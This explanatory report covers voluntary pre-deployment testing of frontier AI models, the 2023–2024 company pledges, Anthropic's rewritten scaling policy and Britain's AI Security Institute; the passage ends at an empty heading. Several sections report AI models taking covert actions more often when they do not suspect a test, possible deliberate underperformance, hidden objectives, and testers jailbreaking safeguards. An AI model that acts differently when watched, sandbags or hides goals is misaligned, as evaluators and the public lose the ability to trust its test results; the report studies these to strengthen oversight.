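# Voluntary Safety Assessment of Frontier AI Models Before Release, and Whether Host Governments Should Be the Assessors

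## What a pre-deployment assessment is and who can carry it out

A pre-deployment assessment examines an AI model's dangerous capabilities, safeguards or behaviour before its general release. Assessors try to find out, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also test whether the model's safeguards, the trained refusals and filters that should prevent such help, hold up against a determined user. The practice concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The companies that train these models are known as developers. Outside the European Union, China and a few US states, hardly any law requires such an assessment. Most assessments since 2023 took place because a developer agreed to them.

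Assessment covers two activities, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. Evaluation measures or characterises something, such as how well a model finds flaws in software. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's statement that its filters run on every product. An assessor can do a good deal of evaluation with only the model, but verification usually requires information from inside the company. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) also distinguishes the model, which is the trained neural network, from the system, which adds an interface, filters and tools. One model can be used in many systems with different risks, so a finding about the model alone may not hold for the product that people use.

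### One model's path to release

Suppose a company has nearly finished an AI model called Heron and wants to release it next month. Its staff have already tested Heron under the company's safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company now invites an outside team to assess the model.

The two sides first settle the terms of access. The testers want a version of Heron that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, permission to switch the filters on and off, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). They also want the developer to promise not to log their test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models but has no legal powers, set out much the same requests in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Developers usually meet such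 requests through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

Outside evaluators often get access late. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Some testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) were getting days instead of the weeks they once had. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, said the windows were short because access is voluntary: "you have to stay on their good side."

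The developer hands over a near-final Heron, because work on the model continues. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models, which are available earlier, but regards it as an open scientific question how similar a proxy must be to the released model. An earlier handover gives testers more time, but the model changes more afterwards. Safeguards can change too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a technique that defeated the safeguards on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. A configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

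Testing starts with the methods that take the least time and labour. In the scheme the AI Security Institute described, automated question sets and multi-step computer tasks come first and take one to two weeks, including quality checks and the report. If they turn up something worrying, specialists spend another week or two on manual work. The deepest tier takes several weeks. It includes full red-teaming, in which experts try to extract dangerous help from the model, and sometimes uplift studies, which compare people using the model with people using ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute designs its experiments and drafts its reports before it receives a model to save time. Even so, a team that has Heron for one week will barely get past the automated tier, and the institute warns against basing strong claims on automated tests alone.

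Throughout, the testers use better prompts, software tools or further training to draw out the most that Heron can do, which is called elicitation. METR (2024) gave three reasons for it: someone may steal or modify the model and improve it; the public will try far more tricks than any test team; and an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the test. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Testers can also overstate what a model can do if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so the AI Security Institute keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

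The testers then give their findings to the developer. They may still not know what the developer found in its own tests. Charnock and colleagues report that in one case OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An attestation is better than no information, but the assessor has to take the company's word for it. Assessors may also withhold details of their methods from the developer, because revealing the full method makes their tests easier to game.

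Finally, the developer decides whether to release Heron. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, from July 2026, illustrates such a decision. OpenAI treated all three versions of the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, placed them below its top level, "Critical", in cybersecurity, and concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risks. Outside testers may inform this decision, but under a voluntary arrangement they do not make it. They do not certify the model as safe either; the AI Security Institute considered the science too young for an evaluation to do that.

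This sequence starts too late for some dangers. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, a practice known as internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before release, although some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use.

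### The arithmetic of short tests

Time matters partly because rare behaviour takes many attempts to find. Let p be the probability that a model does something dangerous in a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all show nothing is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| True rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
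|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 26% | 95% |

Twenty attempts will therefore miss a one-in-a-hundred behaviour about four times out of five. By the same formula, if testers never see the behaviour in n attempts, its true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 300 attempts, that upper limit is about 1%. At that rate, if users of the released model create the same conditions a million times, the behaviour could occur as many as 10,000 times.

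Real tests often include far fewer than 300 attempts per behaviour. According to the AI Security Institute, human red-teamers usually run each scenario only once because their time is costly. Automated tests can repeat a task cheaply, but Axios reported that evaluators often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage cap.

The formula also assumes that the model behaves under test as it will in use, which has become doubtful. A model's recognition that it may be under test, called evaluation awareness, can change p itself. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a joint project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in an evaluation raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages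 lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. More attempts would have measured the lower rate more precisely without revealing the higher one.

### Levels of access

How much an assessor can conclude depends on what the developer lets the assessor see. With black-box access, the assessor can only send inputs and read outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and works whatever the system's inner design. If Heron writes a working attack during testing, the assessor knows it is capable of doing so. Failing to get an attack is much weaker evidence that Heron can't write one, because no one can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs. Stephen Casper and colleagues made this objection in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), when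 voluntary outside audits consisted mainly of such querying.

When the public version of Heron fails to give dangerous instructions, it may be unable to, or it may be refusing. An assessor can estimate the underlying ability by testing a version with reduced safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse. Comparing the two versions shows how much the safeguards reduce dangerous answers. Developers can also share the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, which helps an assessor tell a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a real limit. Charnock and colleagues still class all this as black-box access, since the assessor sees only what the model writes.

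Grey-box access is partial. The assessor may fine-tune the model, or see the probability that it gave to each possible next word. An assessor who can read those probabilities needs fewer samples for the same statistical confidence. White-box access is full access to the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the values the network computes as it works). With these, an assessor can look for signs of deception that don't appear in the model's written output. Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, which Apollo Research cites, found evaluation awareness in the written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%, and unwritten awareness, which only internal probes could detect, at 6.5%. Apollo Research is an evaluator arguing for more access for evaluators, but the figures come from a developer. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried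 white-box methods on a closed frontier model.

Access to a developer's internal documents is separate from depth of access to its model. Training-data records, full reports of the developer's own tests and descriptions of its filters let an assessor check the developer's claims and find out whether a poor score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Without these documents, the assessor can report on the model but can say little about the developer.

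*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests whether deeper access to a model always improves an audit. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each could see into the model, how many queries it had, and how large it was. For measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had substituted a false response for the model's real one, access was decisive. For spotting lies by four large language models, only the first layer of internal access was crucial, and extra access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. The simulated audits used small classifiers and openly available language models, so these trade-offs may not carry over to frontier models. It is still plausible that extra queries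 can make up for shallow access when an auditor is measuring how often something happens, but do much less when the developer or the model may be hiding the answer. The paper also cites an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only queries did not.

Developers have reasons to limit outside access to their models. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, list seven kinds of security risk from such access, including model theft and stolen login credentials. Even next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues think known precautions, such as keeping the weights on the developer's servers or having assessors work on site, can handle most of these risks. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) proposes security clearances for people who look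 inside highly capable models.

### Four possible assessors

Four kinds of body could assess Heron. One is the developer, which knows the model best and can see everything, but also wants to sell the product. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. Company-led assessment also includes work that a developer commissions on terms it sets. OpenAI, for example, brings in outside specialists to probe its models and others to review its testing methods.

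The host government is the government of the country where the developer has its headquarters. The United States is host to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Google DeepMind has its main base in Britain, but its parent company is American. A host government is the assessor when CAISSI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department (called CAISI from June 2025 until autumn 2026), examines an Anthropic model, but not when Britain's AISI examines the same model. Both governments can draw on secret intelligence about weapons and attackers that a private body would lack. They may lack technical expertise, because most of it is in the companies.

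Outside assessors are independent of both developer and government. The best-known examples are METR and Apollo Research. Outside assessors have no product to launch, but they rely on the developer for access and sometimes for payment. Some are now embedded, meaning they have what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, calls "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

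Whether an assessment is voluntary does not depend on who carries it out. AISI is part of the state, but developers may refuse its assessments. The US testing centre works through agreements with five companies. EU law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, and developers do much of this testing themselves. A law can also require a company to test a model without giving anyone else the authority to keep it off the market.

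## The company pledges of 2023 and 2024 and how far they were kept

Developers made their main public promises about testing before release at the White House in July 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain that November, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. None of these promises carried a penalty. Breaking one could damage a company's reputation, but only if outsiders could tell. The value of each promise therefore depends heavily on its wording.

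### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which graded all sixteen. In the text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases within the commitments' scope, with particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, tool use, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The commitments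 were to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

The commitments set no minimum amount of testing. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), said only that independent experts would do the testing "in part". On the day of the announcement, O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, pointed out that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then released. A company whose new model only equalled a rival's could therefore argue that it owed no report. When the second group of companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

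Of these promises, the reporting one is the easiest to catch a company breaking, because outsiders can see when it releases a model it advertises as the best available but publishes no account of the safety tests. However, the text sets no deadline for the report. A breach of the red-teaming promise would be much harder to show, because a few days' work by one outside expert might count as keeping it.

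Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine practices they could adopt, including setting risk thresholds in advance and preparing to pause if a model reached one without the agreed protections. The government said it was not mandating any of them.

At the summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. On testing, the summit produced a statement by the British chair, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), rather than a text for companies to sign. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. Governments acknowledged a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations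 are undertaken" for frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after deployment. This gave the host government the first responsibility, but the statement preserved the responsibilities of other countries where people use the models. Governments planned to share results with those countries where they could do so safely. In its press release, the UK government presented the arrangement as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies.

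The chair's statement does not specify any models, how long access would last, or which companies agreed to give it. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment. It cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. If the four made such a promise, it was not in the published statement, so the public had no wording to hold them to.

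The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at Seoul on 21 May 2024, were more detailed. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen companies, including Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. A company that could not do so would, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all.

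The signatories also promised to assess risks before deployment and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part. The Seoul text lists home governments, its term for host governments, as possible evaluators, advisers on thresholds and recipients of information too sensitive to publish. It qualifies each role with "as appropriate", which leaves their involvement to the company's judgement.

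Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but it is harder for outsiders to tell whether it has released a model above its own threshold, because the company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. According to the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the text does not specify who should be able to do this.

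### Grading the promises

Wang and colleagues broke the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and applied them to all sixteen companies. A company earned a point if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

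The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than a year to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business practices better. If that is right, high scores may partly reflect what those companies would have done anyway.

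| White House commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Internal and external red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The top score overstates how well the companies did, because those that made no audio or image models received full marks. The eight that made them averaged 84%. For the security of model weights, Wang and colleagues report a score of 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which they list among the companies with no points in one passage but give full marks in their score table.

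Seven of the sixteen companies showed that they had done internal red-teaming, and eight showed that they had used outsiders. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks on the White House list. They were also the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. All sixteen companies had published what their models could do, which they have commercial reasons to do with or without a pledge, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published safety evaluations.

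A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish evidence, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect model weights. Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. External red-teaming gets the same yes-or-no mark whether experts spent a month on it or an afternoon. The documents also cannot show whether a worrying result ever changed a release.

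In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) separately examined the frameworks promised at Seoul. By their count, only twelve companies had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, so at least four of the sixteen original signatories had not. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, scored the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers recorded supporting quotations and their reasoning.

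Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every element would have scored 54%. Median scores in the four areas ranged from 16% for identifying risks to 21% for reducing them, but scores on some individual elements were much lower. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

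Stelling and colleagues graded what each document commits a company to do, not whether the company did it, so a company could keep every word of a framework that scored 10%. Their criteria are demanding and follow an earlier proposal led by one of them, Siméon Campos. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more important finding here is that most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. It is almost impossible to prove that a company has broken a promise to consider something. This matters more now that the EU and California have begun to build legal duties around these frameworks.

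Neither set of scores covers 2026. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, and Stelling and colleagues published two months before Anthropic, which they scored highest, rewrote its framework. Both studies predate the White House accord of September 2026.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro complaint

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, advertising it as ahead of its rivals on common benchmarks, and published no safety report with it. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that Google had run safety tests, which it would describe when the model went into full production. But Google had already opened the model to all its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions according to TIME.

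Google published a model card, a developer's description of a model and its tests, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. The document reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". PauseAI, the activist group that published the letter, based its case on two of the Seoul commitments. Its *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that the company violated the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment, because Google's first report came weeks late and did not mention external testing. It also accuses Google of explicitly breaking the promise to explain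 whether governments had taken part, since the company had not answered even when reporters asked directly. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories wanted Google to treat public availability as deployment, commit to a timetable for its reports, and name every government agency and outside tester involved, with the dates of their work.

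Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers helped check its models, including Gemini 2.5. A spokesperson told TIME that the outside testers had included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the company said it had given the model to the institute only after the release on 25 March.

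The complaint about assessment before deployment is hard to prove. Google says it tested the model beforehand, outsiders cannot easily check, and the Seoul text called for external evaluations only "as appropriate". The complaint about disclosure is stronger. Google took five months to say whether the institute had been involved, and then said so in reply to a magazine. The Seoul text sets no deadline, but an answer that late was of little use to anyone deciding in March whether to trust the model. Google had also promised at the White House, again without a deadline, to report on major releases, and Fortune (2025) judged that this promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro.

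The institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro after the public did. Its findings might have helped Google fix problems later, but they could not have influenced the decision to release. Google's reply was accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the institute had checked the model before the public used it.

Google was not obviously the worst offender. When the letter appeared, xAI had not published a safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI had published one for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release. It had declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The White House commitments leave room for this argument because their scope is narrow. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said that the group had concentrated on Google because of its proximity. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

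### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

While Google disputed what its promises required, Anthropic publicly rewrote one of its own. In September 2023 it had become the first company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy was a series of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, and it would pause if it could not put them in place. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, Williams and Freund recall that Anthropic had publicly promised not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate protections.

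Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic remains committed to its existing protections. Stronger ones, such as security that could stop a state from stealing a model's weights, became recommendations that it will promote but does not promise to follow alone.

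Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until it has matched them. Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, where the commercial pressure to carry on would probably be greatest.

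Anthropic (2026) explained the change mainly as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. One executive, quoted by Semafor, said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably require government help.

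Another reason was the difficulty of assessment. Anthropic had expected its capability thresholds to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, but they were far more ambiguous in practice. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had an incentive under the old policy not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

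The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the change as part of a progressive weakening of commitments across the industry as profit incentives grew. It argued that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now had a robust commitment against releasing models it judged highly dangerous. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

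Williams and Freund have more mixed views of the change. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without offering anything in return. If the problem is collective action, they add, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. But they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not have kept. They also welcome the public list of safety goals that Anthropic introduced at the same time, and the new risk reports, published every three to six months, which explain its decisions and cover some models used only inside the company. However, Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, because independent review of the reports is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

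Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on how one reads the old policy. Many people took the commitment to pause as unconditional, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. But a footnote in the policy's second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent measures. The footnote weakens the charge that Anthropic abandoned a firm commitment in 2026, but it also means the earlier commitment was less firm than it appeared.

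Anthropic had already made smaller revisions. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days past the three-month limit in its policy, and it extended the limit to six months. It said that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by employees. Both explanations are plausible, and Anthropic published them, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. Both times, though, Anthropic changed a standard that it had to meet itself.

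Anthropic can change the policy without any outsider's consent. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. Anthropic only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Version 3.1, from April 2026, clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought fit, which any company can do without a policy. Version 3.2, later that month, allowed the trust to request external reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

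Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, including the promise not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. But the Seoul text also allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company publicly explains why, and Anthropic did explain.

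## Britain's AI Security Institute: testing without legal powers

The company pledges gave outsiders no right to examine a model. The British government tried to make up for this with expertise rather than law. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, it set up the body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) to give governments their own understanding of frontier models. AISI can ask a developer for a model, test it and report its findings to the developer, but it has no power to demand access or to delay or block a release.

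### Access by agreement

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI depends on developers' goodwill. Early access seems to have been patchy. AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment, but Politico reported that April that three of the four major developers had not given it the access they had agreed to. By October 2024, AISI had carried out several pre-deployment tests.

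In return, developers learn about vulnerabilities they would rather fix before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens through its pre-deployment work. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary projects in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and AISI and its US counterpart looked for weaknesses.

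A developer that hands over an unreleased model risks a leak. To reduce that risk, the AI Security Institute (AISI) says it gives each major company and each pre-deployment test a code name, restricts information to named groups of staff who need it, and regularly hires or assigns people to try to break into its systems.

These arrangements give companies reasons to cooperate, but a company can still decline. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release, and that only US organisations vetted the model. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government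 to widen access in the US and abroad.

It is unclear how much of this was Anthropic's own choice. In June, the US government had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5, the previous generation. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among US developers. But a developer might also hold a model back because it expects its own government to object. The British government's public response was mild, with the Cabinet Office saying that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

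The break did not last. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model at about the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, and it later tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also limited Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, which reduced the danger of misuse. Even so, Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards and specialised in hacking and biology, two of the subjects AISI was set up to examine, and the British government had no power to require a test.

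### Staff, money and models

AISI had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024. By October 2026 it had more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it has attracted such people despite paying less than the private sector. In December 2025 AISI said it had studied more than 30 frontier systems over the previous two years, although some of this research took place after release, and the depth of the tests varied.

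AISI's annual funding is £80 million, according to a speech by Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, on 5 December 2026. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Metreweli compared this with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion a year, which is at least 25,000 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, since the larger sum covers AI of every kind and a tester doesn't need to match what a developer spends on building a model. But AISI must hire from the same small pool of specialists as the developers and keep designing harder tests as the models improve.

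### Choosing models and designing tests

AISI concentrates on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It can roughly guess in advance which models these will be from the computing power used in training, because more computing power tends to produce a more capable model. The institute acknowledged in 2024 that this approach could miss other dangerous systems. It might overlook a less capable model with specialised training in biology, for instance.

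The results of a single test before release can also go out of date. AISI has proposed testing models again when a developer adds a significant feature, such as web search, or when outsiders find new ways to make a model more capable. It already runs some tests after release, partly to provide a baseline for the next model.

In October 2024 AISI described four priorities. The first was misuse, especially in chemistry, biology and hacking. The others were a model's effects on people and society, its ability to act autonomously, and the strength of its safeguards. Within each area, testers start by asking who might cause harm, what that person would need to do, and which steps a model could help with. If they are concerned about a beginner, they write prompts as a beginner would or take them from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems.

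AISI often tests hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model receives a set of software tools and has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. A program can check whether the model found it, so AISI can run many such exercises without a person grading them. Scores vary a good deal between kinds of hacking, and AISI does not treat a poor result in one kind as reassurance about the rest.

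Chemistry and biology are harder to test because no responsible tester can let someone try to make a weapon. AISI uses substitutes, such as asking the model to give instructions or solve a practical problem for a related but harmless task. Specialists write the marking criteria, another AI model grades the answers, and AISI compares its grades with those of human experts. The testers still have to show that success on the substitute task is evidence of the real danger. This is a serious weakness of biological testing in general, and Anthropic faced it when its models began to pass the company's quick tests.

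To test autonomy, testers give a model long tasks that require planning and the use of tools. They may also give it a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far it gets. To test safeguards, they choose requests the model should refuse and try to get it to comply.

A raw score means little on its own, so AISI compares a model's results with those of earlier models or of people, either experts or novices depending on the danger. It also tries to give partial credit for unfinished tasks. If successive models complete two, five and then eight stages of a ten-stage task, testers can see that models are getting closer to a dangerous capability before any of them finishes the task.

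In 2024, AISI had no agreed point at which a test result becomes unacceptable. It had begun to identify such thresholds and hoped to define in advance which results would cross them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the absence of defined risk thresholds first among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Without a threshold, AISI can tell a company that its new model is much better at hacking than the last one, but it has no agreed basis for saying that the model is too dangerous to release.

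### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Mythos Preview

In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed that their institutes would test advanced models together and share research, staff and access to models. On 19 November the institutes published the results of a joint pre-deployment test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a month later they published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1. Less than four weeks before the first report, AISI had published an account of its own methods, in which it called its tiers of testing a work in progress.

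Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag task, the hardest kind of hacking exercise AISI used, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded at 73% of such tasks.

AISI also gave Mythos Preview a longer exercise called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

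With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. This uncertainty matters less for judging danger, because one complete takeover is enough to show that the model can carry one out. An attacker who succeeds three times in ten and can start again after each failure also has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Those odds might not hold outside a simulation, where real defenders might notice the failures and respond.

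Opus 4.6's failure to finish is weaker evidence, because AISI has said it is far from being able to claim that it gets everything out of a model that a determined attacker could.

### What a clean result is worth

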